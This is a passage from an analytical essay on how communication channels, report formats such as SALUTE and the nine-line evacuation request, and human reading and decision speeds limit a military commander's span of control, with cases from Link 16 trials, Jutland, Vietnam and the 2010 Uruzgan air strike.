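
Link 16 is a military data link that divides each second into 128 time slots and assigns slots to the aircraft on the network, so stations don't compete for airtime. One slot can carry an accurate description of one aircraft's position and movement. Every station receives all the transmissions, and a cockpit screen displays them.

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had Link 16 and voice radio with F-15s that had only voice. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties, in engagements that ranged from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. Radar aircraft directed the F-15s in every case, and the opposing side's capability stayed the same. RAND analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005). By day, the F-15s with only voice shot down 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost, and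 those with Link 16 shot down 8.11. By night the ratios were 3.62 and 9.40. The data link multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6 in both conditions.

According to RAND, pilots without the data link each followed two voice channels, one for the radar aircraft's reports and one for talk among the fighters. Even with a brevity code, a channel could carry only about three aircraft positions every ten seconds, and RAND treated a position more than ten seconds old as useless in a close fight. In a four-against-four engagement, pilots had nine aircraft to follow, including the radar aircraft. Reading out all nine positions would take thirty seconds, so at most three could be current at any moment. Link 16 had far more capacity than it needed for nine aircraft.

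Saving airtime was only part of the pilots' gain. With voice, pilots had to turn each spoken description into a place and direction in their heads, then imagine where that aircraft had moved while they listened to the next one. The screen showed them each aircraft's current position. Pilots told RAND that they spent less time working out where everyone was, and that wingmen could attack instead of spending nearly all their time gathering information. The trial changed the channel and the display together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement.

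RAND also had no measurements of what the pilots knew or how they decided, so it relied on interviews with a handful of pilots and a model of one typical engagement. The kill ratios are strong evidence that voice held the fighters back, because both groups had the same type of aircraft and the same sensors. But nobody tested how many fighters one controller could direct, so the trial gives no figure for span. A British comparison also suggests that voice limited the fighters. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications, the best Royal Air Force pilots had managed only draws against F-15s, but they reached about four to one against voice-only F-15s once they had Link 16. They had also adopted new tactics, which may account for some of the change.

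### Signals at Jutland

A fast channel helps less when messages wait elsewhere on their way. At Jutland, Admiral Sir John Jellicoe commanded the British Grand Fleet from the battleship Iron Duke, while Vice-Admiral Sir David Beatty led the battle cruisers from the Lion. They signalled by flags, lamps, semaphore and wireless telegraphy.

The surviving messages are only part of the traffic. The log from the Naval War College mentions about 800 British messages, most of them visual, in the 21 hours before contact, and about 2,000 more after the battle as the fleet returned to its bases. The log cannot give a total for the flagship because these figures cover the whole fleet and the compiler did not know how messages had been selected for the official sources.

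*Signaling*, an article on a website about the battle, cites the naval historian Harper's count of 42 wireless and 85 lamp signals for the flagship between 9.17 pm and 2.20 am. That averages one signal every 2.4 minutes across two kinds of channel. A voice net could easily carry this rate, but signalmen had to spell out each message in Morse, and some messages also had to be enciphered.

Flags had a different weakness, because each ship had to repeat a signal to the next and the delays added up. At about a minute per ship, an order could take half an hour to pass from one end to the other of a line of 29 large ships almost eight miles long. The flagship often took a place in the middle of the line for this reason.

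The most important wireless messages were also delayed or lost. At 7.47 pm Beatty asked for the leading battleships to follow him to cut off the German fleet. His message took seven minutes to arrive, according to *The Vital Signal*, a 1920 newspaper report. The same article says that a destroyer leader's report of sighting enemy battleships at 1.52 am never reached the Iron Duke. At 10.41 pm the Admiralty in London transmitted the news that the German fleet was heading home. It reached the Iron Duke's cipher room at about 12.05 am, and Jellicoe saw it between ten and twenty-five minutes later, according to *Decryption and Intelligence*. By then he had lost confidence in the Admiralty's intelligence.

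Earlier that evening, Jellicoe had needed the position of the German battleships before he could form his own line. He asked Beatty at 6.01 pm, and the first reply gave only the position of the enemy battle cruisers. *British Battlefield Intelligence* puts Beatty's sighting of the main fleet at 6.14, and Jellicoe then decided within two minutes. He had too few useful reports, so Jutland is weak evidence that message volume limited his span. It illustrates how delay and loss can leave a commander uninformed even when channels are far from full.

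### Jamming and limited bandwidth

The Germans jammed British wireless at Jutland with some success, and damage to the Lion's aerials also interrupted its wireless. Jamming reduces a net's capacity because messages fail and operators must repeat them. If a share p of exchanges fails and operators repeat each one until it succeeds, the average report needs 1/(1 − p) attempts, so it takes twice the airtime when half of them fail.

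An enemy has the most reason to jam during an attack, when subordinates also have the most to report. In the earlier example, a net with 25-second exchanges could serve 14 subordinates at six reports an hour each, but only four at eighteen. If half of the exchanges also fail, it can serve only two. The number may be even lower, since people who hear nothing call again to check whether their radios work. Noise also forces operators to speak slowly and spell words out, which lengthens the exchanges that succeed.

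Armies now plan for radio disruption as normal. Watling (2023), in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, argues that communications must "degrade gracefully" while the enemy constantly disrupts the spectrum. He draws on experiments with new systems and on observation of exercises and operations. Sensors now detect far more than people can pass on by voice, but fast, high-bandwidth links need more power than most small units can supply.

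Watling therefore proposes three kinds of network instead of one. Small units would share positions and sightings over low-bandwidth networks in which each radio can relay for the others. A second network would carry urgent targeting data from sensors to weapons, with priority rules. Headquarters would exchange orders and situation reports over a third, satellite network, where some delay is acceptable. A surge of targeting data then need not crowd out a platoon's warning to its neighbour. The three networks must still share some data, so they need common formats.

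Watling argues for a design but does not measure how many subordinates it would let a commander direct. He warns that commanders who can see small units' actions directly may be tempted to interfere, which would restore some of the traffic the design saves.

Movement reduces capacity even without an enemy. *Maneuver the Net* (Viall 2001), a US Army monograph, contrasts the communications a force builds up around a base with the much more limited links it can extend to units on the move. Hills block radio signals, and congestion slows computer networks. An advancing battalion may therefore have the least capacity when its plan is changing fastest.

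Transmitting also reveals where the sender is. At Jutland, British stations took bearings on the Elbing's sighting report, and about forty minutes later Jellicoe had a position for the ship that was wrong by about 12 miles. Today the enemy may respond to a transmission with long-range fire. Watling proposes transmitting continuously but ambiguously, so that a burst of signals no longer reveals a headquarters. Units can also stay hidden by keeping radio silence, but they lose channel capacity.

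A force can also keep a second channel ready for when the first one fails. The US Army manual describes how British paratroopers landed at Arnhem in 1944 with the wrong crystals for their radios and could not contact the relief column at Nijmegen, a few miles away. The telephone system was still working, and the Dutch resistance used it throughout the battle to talk between the two towns. The resistance assumed that the paratroopers had radio contact, and none of the paratroopers thought to ask for a telephone.

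## Report formats and what they save

A unit that cannot get more airtime can still send shorter reports. A report format is a code that sender and receiver have agreed on in advance. Both know the questions and their order, so the sender has to transmit only the answers. The U.S. Army's *Report and Message Formats* (2007) contains more than a hundred such forms, each with numbered lines. Over the radio, the sender normally gives each line's number but not its name, and the receiver writes the answer on the same line of his own copy.

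On the American request for casualty evacuation, "We'll need a hoist to get him out" becomes "Line four, bravo", because the rest of the sentence is already on the receiver's form. In Shannon's terms, a line with four equally likely answers carries two bits, so one spoken letter is more than enough for it.

### Popham's signal code

The Royal Navy used the same idea long before radio. The naval officer Home Popham compiled a numbered vocabulary, and ships sent the numbers as hoists, groups of flags flown together. According to PlanetCalc's *Popham Telegraph Code*, the Admiralty adopted the vocabulary in 1803, and it had numbers for whole sentences as well as words.

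Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Nelson wanted to signal "England confides that every man will do his duty", where "confides" meant "is confident". According to Naval Marine Archive's *England expects that every man will do his duty*, "confides" was not in the signal vocabulary, so Lieutenant Pasco suggested "expects", which took one hoist instead of the eight needed to spell "confides". "Duty" was also missing, so the signallers spelled it with four hoists. The final signal took 12 hoists, compared with 39 if they had spelled out every word.

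Popham's code sent a word in one hoist if it was in his vocabulary, but any other word had to be spelled out. In Nelson's nine-word signal at Trafalgar, "duty" was spelled out and took four of the twelve hoists. Nelson had wanted to say "confides", but it was not in the vocabulary, so his signal officer suggested "expects", which turned an expression of confidence into something closer to an order.

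### Formats for the radio

American soldiers report enemy sightings under the headings size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment (SALUTE). Army Study Guide, a training website for soldiers, recommends these headings for the spot report, which has to arrive quickly. An observer who cannot identify the enemy's unit describes uniforms, badges or vehicle markings instead. He reports ten infantrymen rather than "a squad", and three tanks rather than "a platoon", because he has counted the men and tanks but only inferred the unit.

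The nine-line evacuation request goes further by replacing most answers with letters. The table combines the versions in Army Study Guide's *9 Line MEDEVAC Request* and Joint Base Langley-Eustis' *9 Line Medical Evacuation Request*.

| Line | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick-up site | Grid reference |
| 2 | Radio contact | Frequency and call sign |
| 3 | Number of patients by urgency | A urgent, B urgent with surgery needed, C priority, D routine, E for convenience only |
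| 4 | Special equipment | A nothing, B hoist, C extraction gear, D ventilator |
| 5 | Number of patients by type | L on a stretcher, A able to walk |
| 6 | Security at the site (in peacetime, wounds and illnesses) | N no enemy, P possible enemy, E enemy present, X armed escort needed |
| 7 | Marking of the site | A panels, B pyrotechnics, C smoke, D none, E other |
| 8 | Patients' nationality and status | Codes for military, civilian or prisoner |
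| 9 | Contamination (in peacetime, terrain) | N nuclear, B biological, C chemical |

*Making an Evacuation Request*, an excerpt from an army medical course, sets a standard of 25 seconds for the transmission. The order of the lines also saves time, because the mission can begin once the first five have arrived and the sender can pass the other four while the helicopter is in the air.

Actual requests can be much slower. Polanco (2017), in *7ATC's Safety Focus*, reports that the aviation safety officer at the American training area in Grafenwoehr, Germany, had not received a complete nine-line request, or even five complete lines, in about nine months. Requests often turned into conversations lasting a couple of minutes, roughly five times the standard. Some units gave the wrong grid reference for their own position. At a different training area, a request listed one heat casualty when there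 were four, and the crew had to rearrange the aircraft at the last minute. These are two people's recollections rather than a count, but they suggest that a format saves little time if the sender has not practised it. The staff at Grafenwoehr responded by printing the nine lines on a pocket card.

Sender and receiver also need the same version of the code. On line 5, Army Study Guide uses A for a stretcher patient and B for one who can walk, but the Langley-Eustis card uses A for a patient who can walk. If a soldier had learned one list and the crew had learned the other, the crew would prepare for the wrong kind of patient.

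Brevity words replace whole phrases. "Wilco", for example, means that the operator has understood the message and will comply. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide* (1998) includes a sample grid of 100 squares, each containing a word or phrase. A patrol that wants to know when it will be picked up sends "4D", and the answer is "0700". Shorter transmissions make a patrol harder for the enemy to locate. The Marines change the codes periodically because an enemy may work them out. The sample grid is valid for only twelve days, so everyone on the net must keep getting new copies.

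Precedence is a mark in the heading of a message that shows how soon it needs attention. The American levels, in ascending order, are routine, priority, immediate and flash. A report of a serious accident goes over the command net as flash. An operator can use the marks to sort messages by urgency before reading them.

Units send situation reports at set times as well as after events, to tell a superior where they are and what state they are in. The first seven lines of the form in Army Study Guide's *Commander's Situation Report [SITREP]* give only the time, references, and the units' identities and locations. According to Army Study Guide's *Report and Message Formats*, units also report the status of their intelligence collectors every four hours, and whenever they lose one or lose contact with it.

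### What a format saves on one sighting

Suppose an observer sees tanks and infantry near a village. In free speech, he might say:

"We've got some enemy down here by the road that comes out of the village. I can see three tanks, and there are some soldiers with them, I'd say about ten. It looks as if they're digging in. They've got a mortar with them as well. I can't make out which unit they're from. We're looking at the bend just past the bridge, that's grid Alpha Romeo one two one nine eight nine, and we first saw them at about twenty past two."

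That is 83 words, or 33 seconds at 150 words a minute. In SALUTE form, he would say:

"Size, three tanks, ten infantry. Activity, digging in. Location, Alpha Romeo one two one nine eight nine. Unit, unknown. Time, one four two zero. Equipment, one mortar."

This version has 27 words and takes 11 seconds. The call-up, answer, acknowledgement and gaps between them add about ten seconds to either version, so the whole exchange falls from 43 seconds to 21. The table shows the results of the load formula for both times, with utilisation capped at 60 per cent and no outside traffic. The last row is for a commander who listens to each exchange himself and then needs a minute to decide.

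| Maximum number of subordinates | Free speech | SALUTE |
|---|---|---|
| Radio net, 6 reports an hour each | 8 | 17 |
| Radio net, 18 reports an hour each | 2 | 5 |
| Commander, 6 reports an hour each | 3 | 4 |

The format doubles the number of subordinates that the net can carry but lets the commander handle only one more, because it does not shorten the time he needs to decide. Further compression would also have limited effect on the net. Even if the report took no time, the ten seconds of calling and acknowledging would limit the net to 36 subordinates at six reports an hour.

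SALUTE would save less airtime for an observer who is already terse. It might save more for a careless one, because without the format he could forget the grid reference, and headquarters would have to use more airtime to ask for it and get the answer.

### Automatic position reports

A vehicle with a navigation receiver and a data link can report its position without anyone speaking. The position appears on a map on other people's screens, so nobody has to ask where the vehicle is.

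The most detailed measurements of the effect on voice traffic come from tank simulators at Fort Knox, Kentucky. *Evaluation of the Combat Vehicle Command and Control System* (Leibrecht, Meade, Schmidt and colleagues, 1993) compared twelve battalions in the same simulated battle. Six had voice radio and paper maps. The other six also had automatic positions, on-screen report forms, digital orders and an extra thermal sight for the tank commander. In each battalion, soldiers crewed the tanks of eight senior officers, including the battalion commander and three company commanders, and the simulation supplied the other tanks.

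In the first stage of the battle, voice-only battalions averaged 36 minutes of speech on the command net, and battalions with the new equipment averaged 20. On the battalion's other net, for operations and intelligence, the averages were 17.5 minutes and about five. Across all the nets and the first two stages, the reductions in speech ranged from 37 to 72 per cent. Transmissions averaged three to five seconds in both groups, so the saving came from making fewer of them. Officers in the voice-only battalions often complained that they could not get onto the command net to report critical events, while those with the new equipment were surprised at how quiet it was.

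On-screen forms also prompted officers for details they left out by voice. Two-thirds of the voice-only group's requests for artillery fire lacked the target's location. When officers relayed intelligence reports by voice, they often omitted the enemy vehicles' number, activity or heading. SALUTE covers number and activity, so knowing a format evidently does not ensure that people fill it in under pressure.

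Much of the traffic only moved from the radio to the screen. In their companion report, *The Combat Vehicle Command and Control System*, Meade, Lozicki, Leibrecht and colleagues (1994) found that voice-only crews each sent an average of 9.7 formal reports per stage. Crews with the new equipment sent only 2.1 by voice, but about as many in total counting digital reports, which somebody still had to read. A questionnaire after the battle found no consistent difference in how well the two groups knew the situation. Meade and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire came too late to detect one, because both groups had just received fresh reports.

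The trial cannot show how much of the saving came from automatic positions, because the battalions received all the equipment together. Commanders and operations officers made fewer calls to their headquarters to coordinate and share information, about five instead of 13 or 14 in the first stage. Position data and digital orders may each account for some of that drop.

Unlike those on real radios, the simulated data messages also arrived instantly and took no airtime from voice. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Digital battlefield* describes an army exercise in California in which radios that carried position data failed to deliver an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of voice messages. Engineers traced the fault to how the radios' anti-jamming feature responded to an unusually large volume of transmissions. If lost messages were repeated until they got through, a 15 per cent loss would add about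 18 per cent to voice airtime. That would cancel some, but not most, of the saving at Fort Knox.

Evidence from real operations also supports this but doesn't quantify the savings. *Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below/Blue Force Tracker (FBCB2/BFT) Block I*, an assessment of the American position-tracking system, draws on interviews, surveys and reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. It found that text messages reduced voice traffic and that commanders spent less time requesting positions. But with its attached equipment, the system averaged only about 100 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 500, so crews who relied on it still needed to know how to report by voice.

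An old position report can also lead someone to ask for the position again by radio. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre in two minutes, so anyone about to fire near it would want a position less than two minutes old. According to the U.S. Army's *Army fields next-generation blue force tracking system*, a newer satellite network in many cases cut the time between updates from minutes to seconds.

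### What formats cost

A form has no place for information its designers left out. In wartime, the nine-line request shows how urgent a patient's case is but not what is wrong with him. Medics therefore add what *9-Line MEDEVAC and MIST Preparation* (2021) calls a MIST report, which covers the mechanism of injury, the injury itself, the symptoms and the treatment given. They send a separate report for each casualty.

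Designers can add lines to a format, but then every sender has more to work through. The American form for serious incidents has a line for expected publicity and up to ten details about each person involved, including pay grade and security clearance, even though the report is sent at flash precedence. Most formats in the U.S. Army manual have a narrative line near the end for anything else. This lets senders report what the other lines don't cover, but they have to use their own words, and the receiver has to listen for what matters.

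Omitted lines can be ambiguous. Under the army's rules, senders leave out lines that contain no information unless a negative report is necessary. The U.S. Marine Corps lets patrols omit lines that are "either not known or not required". If a patrol describes a landing site but leaves out the line on enemy positions, headquarters cannot tell whether the patrol saw no enemy, had no chance to look or forgot the line. Headquarters would need another exchange to find out, and it could lose an aircraft if it assumed that there was no enemy.

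Periodic reports take up time even when nothing has happened. If five companies each send a two-minute situation report every hour, the reports fill ten minutes, or 17 per cent of the net's time. Someone at headquarters must also read them and compare them with the previous set to see what has changed. In the voice-only battalions at Fort Knox, situation reports made up 21 per cent of the formal reports from company officers in the first stage, slightly more than reports of enemy sightings. The figure does not show how many contained anything new.

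A report that nothing has changed still shows that the unit is alive and its radio works, which silence does not. The Marines save airtime by letting a patrol send "NC", for "no change", for any information from its briefing that still holds. They also set times for routine reports, while headquarters listens around the clock for urgent ones. Those times need to be staggered so that the reports do not all queue for the net at once.

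Formats can also remove signs of doubt. In the example, the observer first said "I'd say about ten" soldiers and "It looks as if they're digging in". In SALUTE form these became "ten infantry" and "digging in", which sound as certain as the grid reference. A commander who receives four such reports cannot tell which senders counted the men and which guessed. The observer could show doubt by adding one word, such as "about" or "possibly", but SALUTE has no heading for certainty.

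Reports sent on a screen also lose the sender's tone of voice. The officers at Fort Knox who had digital forms still sent about a fifth to a quarter of their reports by voice, mostly sightings, first contacts with the enemy and situation reports. Leibrecht and colleagues thought the officers chose voice when urgency or tone mattered, accepting less accurate locations in return.

Precedence is supposed to convey urgency without tone of voice, but senders have a reason to exaggerate it. A flight medic told Polanco that soldiers sometimes reported minor injuries, such as a twisted ankle, as urgent, which could tie up a helicopter for a patient who could have gone by road. Exaggeration mainly delays other senders' reports. In the earlier example of a commander with eight subordinates, a quarter of the reports were urgent, and these waited one minute on average while routine ones waited five.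 If senders marked three-quarters of the same reports as urgent, the commander would have no more work, but the average wait would double to two minutes for reports marked urgent, including those that really were, and to ten minutes for routine ones.

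## The commander's listening, reading and decision time

In the earlier example, the SALUTE format let the net carry twice as many subordinates, but the commander could take on only one more because he still needed a minute to decide. He is the last channel a report passes through, and he has to take in the words, recall the situation they refer to and choose what to do. Psychologists have measured how fast people take in words, but they know much less about how long a commander needs to recall the situation and decide.

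### Reading and listening speeds

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal speed. People who read English as a second language are slower, which matters in a multinational headquarters.

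Speech is slower than silent reading mainly because of the speaker. People read aloud at about 183 words a minute, and audiobooks run at 140 to 180, but listeners can follow faster speech. A 1969 review that Brysbaert cites found that comprehension of sped-up recordings falls slowly until about 275 words a minute and faster after that. *A Lingering Question Addressed* found in a direct comparison that people read silently at very close to their most efficient listening rate.

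Listeners need dense material to be delivered more slowly. One study in Brysbaert's review found that the best rate for dense radio news was 170 words a minute. In another, any increase in speed reduced comprehension of a formal lecture, although listeners could still answer questions about strings of numbers and letters at nearly twice the normal speed. So an operator who reads back a grid reference correctly may not have understood the report that contained it.

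At these speeds, a 100-word report takes about 25 seconds to read, or between 20 and 34 seconds for most adults. Listening to it at 150 words a minute takes 40 seconds. Skimming is faster, but nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Reading for mistakes is slower. An American test asked students to find the word that didn't fit in each of a series of difficult paragraphs. Students read 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those speeds, the same report would take 39 to 46 seconds. A commander who must notice that a report contradicts his map probably reads at a speed closer to those students' than to that of someone reading a magazine.

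Next he must recall where the unit is, what he last told it to do and what its neighbours are doing, and then decide. The table shows how many subordinates he can direct if each sends six 100-word reports an hour and he keeps utilisation at or below 60 per cent. The times for recalling and deciding are assumptions.

| Time to recall and decide | Reports read | Reports heard |
|---|---|---|
| None (he only takes them in) | 14 | 9 |
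| 40 seconds | 5 | 4 |
| 80 seconds | 3 | 3 |

Using text instead of voice lets someone who only keeps a log handle five more subordinates, but it adds none for a commander who needs 80 seconds to recall and decide. That commander could direct only four subordinates even if he took in every report instantly.

### Decision times in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on decision time used lamps and keys. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick arranged ten lamps in a rough circle and gave his subject ten keys, one for each lamp. He varied the number of lamps in use and measured how long the subject took to press the right key. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload*, a review for the Canadian government, gives the equation that fitted Hick's data best:

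t = b·log(n + 1),

where n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant. Because the relation is logarithmic, going from one lamp to three adds as much time as going from three to seven. Several such experiments put human capacity at about six bits a second, though others found 12 to 24. At six bits a second, choosing among eight equally likely lamps takes half a second.

A commander choosing among eight courses of action would take longer than Hick's subject, who knew all the possible answers beforehand and had one correct key for each lamp. A commander often has to work out what his options are and what each would lead to.

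Practice also changed the results. In one experiment, people at first responded more slowly to four lights than to two, but the difference disappeared with enough practice. In another, people rested their fingers on metal plates and pressed whichever one vibrated. They were as fast with eight plates as with two. A commander may therefore need little time for a well-drilled response to a familiar report, however many alternatives there are, but several minutes for an unfamiliar choice between two roads.

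### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) compares many tasks to estimate a general speed limit for human behaviour. Its standard example is a good typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits a second. Expert typists slow down sharply when the characters are random, because they can no longer predict what comes next.

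The other tasks gave similar rates. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second, and good players of the computer game StarCraft manage about ten. The senses collect roughly a billion bits a second, so people discard almost all of it.

The figures depend on what the researchers count. Zheng and Meister list 13 bits a second for understanding spoken English but 39 for speech itself. They calculated the lower figure from the number of words and the predictability of their letters, while the higher one is based on the information in syllables. They also list 28 to 45 bits a second for reading. "About ten" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, too rough to set a precise limit for someone who reads reports.

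The main criticism, from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which may involve far more information (Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). Sauerbrei accepts the result for conscious tasks and called that part "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). The objection has little bearing on command, since a commander listens to reports and decides on them deliberately.

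A bigger difficulty for command is that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. A commander's yes or no to a request to open fire removes at most one bit, however long he considers it. Dividing ten bits a second by the length of a report therefore does not give a span of control.

Zheng and Meister's evidence that people attend to one thing at a time, as Simon argued, is more useful. In a room full of conversations, the brain selects one speaker before it separates the words, so the listener cannot follow the others at the same time. Zheng and Meister consider the reason for this an open question.

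According to Taylor, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded that people can deal with two messages at once if both contain little information. A company commander who listens to two nets can therefore probably catch his own call sign on one while he follows a report on the other. But he can't follow two sighting reports at once, and in the earlier example of a crisis, two people were talking to him at the same time for 31 per cent of the time.

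### The number seven

A different and widely known limit, the number seven, comes from psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper *The magical number seven plus or minus two*, which brought together two kinds of experiment.

In experiments on absolute judgement, people were given one item at a time and had to say which of a known set it was. They could transmit about 2.5 bits when the items were tones that differed only in pitch, enough to identify about six tones. The figure was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a mark. Spreading the items further apart didn't help. Someone who could identify five high tones and, separately, five low ones could still identify only about five when the two sets were mixed.

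People conveyed more information when the items they judged varied in more than one dimension. Those who judged the horizontal and vertical position of a dot in a square reached 4.4 bits, or about 21 positions. The limit does not apply to relative judgements, in which people compare two items directly.

The other experiments measured memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat in order about half the time. Young adults manage about seven items. The span is similar for binary digits, which carry one bit each, and words, which carry about ten, so the number of bits doesn't set the limit. Miller said that memory is limited by the number of chunks, meaning units that the person already knows. A word is one chunk to someone who knows the language but several to someone who doesn't. Later estimates are often lower, around four chunks. Miller considered it a coincidence that both kinds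 of experiment gave numbers near seven.

Neither kind of experiment involved supervision. A commander does not identify his companies by a single quality such as pitch, and he can look at a map instead of remembering their positions. An experienced officer may also remember three companies in a familiar formation as one chunk. Above all, memory span, like Graicunas's count, leaves out how often subordinates report.

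Ford and colleagues describe how the number became a management rule. In the 1950s some researchers saw an analogy between how many objects a person can perceive at once and how many subordinates a person can direct. Small-group research found that groups of five rated highest for cohesion, and the researchers inferred that these groups were also the most effective. Management consultants then guessed that this reflected a basic limit on information processing and advised managers to supervise no more than five people. The limit of five was therefore based as much on group cohesion as on Miller's measurements.

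Ford and colleagues reject this "rule of five" because it rests on "outmoded concepts" of information processing. By the late 1970s, research had suggested that people can get around many of these limits when procedures are standard, tasks are similar and the organisation makes communication clear. They proposed that span depends on seven factors:

- the tasks
- the organisation's structure
- the complexity of the environment
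- how long the unit's members have worked together
- technology
- the abilities of the commander and his subordinates
- outside organisations

Their argument removes the basis for a universal number, but it does not show that large spans work.

### What people do when overloaded

James G. Miller, another American psychologist, studied what happens when messages arrive faster than someone can handle them. He proposed that output at first rises with input, then levels off at capacity and finally falls towards zero. In his laboratory, people pressed buttons to match the directions of arrows that appeared on a screen at increasing speeds. He also collected results from other researchers. In one experiment that Taylor describes, people responded to numerals projected on a screen. As the numerals came faster, people made more errors, and the information they transmitted per second levelled off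 and then declined.

If a commander's output only levels off, an extra subordinate lengthens the queue, but the commander still deals with as many reports an hour as before. If his output falls, the extra subordinate also reduces the number of reports he deals with from everybody else. The queueing formula assumes that output levels off, so it would understate the harm from adding a subordinate if output falls.

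The evidence for the fall is mixed. Miller believed that similar curves appear at every level of living systems, from cells upwards, but one of the experiments on cells hardly shows a fall. When researchers stimulated a cat's nerve cell up to 28 times a second, it responded every time. At 42 pulses a second it responded to every other pulse, at 61 to every third and at 91 to every fourth. Its response rate therefore dropped from 28 a second to about 21, then stayed roughly level at about 20 and 23.

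Taylor also objects that an experimenter can show that information causes the overload only if increasing the number of possible signals has the same effect as sending signals faster. In the experiment with numerals, sending them faster had the predicted effect, but increasing the number of possible numerals had a much weaker one. People can fail to keep up with faster signals for simpler reasons, such as how fast their hands move.

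Miller's list of responses to overload has lasted better. He distinguished seven, for which the table gives military illustrations.

| Response | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The commander leaves some calls unanswered | He may lose an urgent report |
| Error | He plots one company's position as another's | Wrong orders, and more messages to correct them |
| Queueing | He leaves reports until a lull | Delay, and there may be no lull |
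| Filtering | He takes only reports of enemy contact | He misses a warning that fuel is running out |
| Approximation | He tells every company to halt instead of working out separate orders | The order suits some companies badly |
| More channels | He gives half the reports to his deputy | The two must keep each other informed |
| Escape | He switches off the radio | Nobody decides |

Queueing helps the commander only during a surge of reports. Filtering and approximation can let him direct more subordinates, because filtering reduces the number of reports he handles and approximation reduces the time each one takes. Adding channels increases capacity. Omission also reduces his load, but without a rule about what to leave out, he loses important reports as well as trivial ones. Errors increase the load because someone has to correct them.

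Officers' accounts from Afghanistan and Iraq describe several of these responses. *The Battle of Cognition against the Tyranny of Information Overload* (Bates, 2010), a paper by a US Army major at the Naval War College, collects some of these accounts. In the Marines' 1st Division, data with little bearing on the mission flooded the intelligence sections, and almost every technique for managing the flow failed. In a friendly-fire case in Afghanistan in 2002, there was so much data that air force squadron commanders could not or did not pass much of it to their pilots. But the same account also lists inexperienced staff and friction between levels of command as causes, so it does not isolate the effect of data volume.

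Bates chose these accounts to support his thesis that the military relies too much on information technology. They include no message counts or decision times. One account, by two artillery officers, also warns that a leader with too little information either decides in ignorance or has to ask for more, which wastes time at a critical moment. A commander who cuts his incoming reports too far may get that traffic anyway, as replies to his own questions.

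### American command in Vietnam

The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld gave the best-known account of overload in a whole army. In *Command in War* (1985), he argued that American forces in Vietnam had better communications than any army before them, and that headquarters used this capacity to demand more information than its staff could turn into decisions. More reports did not make the war clearer, and headquarters responded to the uncertainty by asking for more.

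His most vivid example is a company commander in a firefight. The battalion commander circles above him in a helicopter, with the brigade commander higher up and the division commander above them both. Each wants him to tune to their frequency and explain what is happening. If these three superiors and a staff officer each ask for one 25-second exchange every five minutes, they take up 20 minutes of his hour. His span has not changed, but with a ceiling of 60 per cent on his utilisation, he loses more than half of the time he has for his own platoons.

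*Art and Requirements of Command* (Bloom and Farber, 1967) supports part of this account. Bloom and Farber used questionnaires and interviews with American generals, including some who had served in Vietnam. They found that senior commanders there were paying more and more attention to the operational details of fairly small units. Commanders got these details partly through technology and partly through more frequent visits. Bloom and Farber concluded that the two together could not meet commanders' demands for information, and that other people would have to filter some of it.

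The generals said that nothing could replace personal contact, even though their communications were far more reliable than those of the Second World War. Someone who visits a battalion sees how tired its commander is, which a report may leave out. But a general who spends an hour there handles no reports from other units during that time, unless he takes a radio with him.

Several of the problems in Vietnam would have remained even if headquarters had had unlimited time to read. The war had no continuous front line whose movement could show who was winning, so headquarters relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead. Units had reasons to exaggerate those figures, and careful reading would not have corrected them. Officers also commonly held a command for only about six months, so many left soon after learning what was normal in their area. These are problems of measurement and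 experience, although a newcomer also takes longer over each report.

Overload explains the interrupted company commander and the unread reports much better than it explains the outcome of the war. Even in those two cases, superiors created much of the load by choosing to supervise details. They might have asked for even more reports if headquarters had had more capable readers.

### The Uruzgan air strike

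On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. An American special forces team was operating with Afghan troops some miles away, and its commander believed the vehicles were carrying fighters who meant to attack. The crew of a Predator drone, working in Nevada, had watched the convoy on video for more than three hours while talking to the team by radio and exchanging chat messages with other units, including video analysts in Florida.

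Major General Timothy McHale, who led the military's investigation, blamed the drone crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. Army and Air Force officials later attributed the crew's mistake to information overload, telling the New York Times that the crew had to watch the video while taking part in dozens of chat and radio exchanges.

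The crew could not watch the video and read chat at the same time, so every message took attention away from the video, which, unlike a report, was continuous. But dozens of exchanges over three hours would average only one every few minutes, so overload would have come mainly from bursts of messages or from the video itself.

The handling of the analysts' warning about possible children in the convoy also points to another cause. If overload had been the whole explanation, the crew would probably have missed the message or read it too late, but the transcript shows that they read it and disputed it. When the team's air controller asked how old the children were, the crew described them as adolescents, and he answered that a boy of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous. People on both ends of the radio were fitting the evidence to a threat they already expected.

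A heavy load may have made this worse, since someone with little time is less likely to question a first impression. How much worse is unclear from the transcript, which does not show what the same crew would have done with fewer chat messages. But fewer messages alone would probably not have saved the convoy, because the most important warning got through and the people who received it explained it away.

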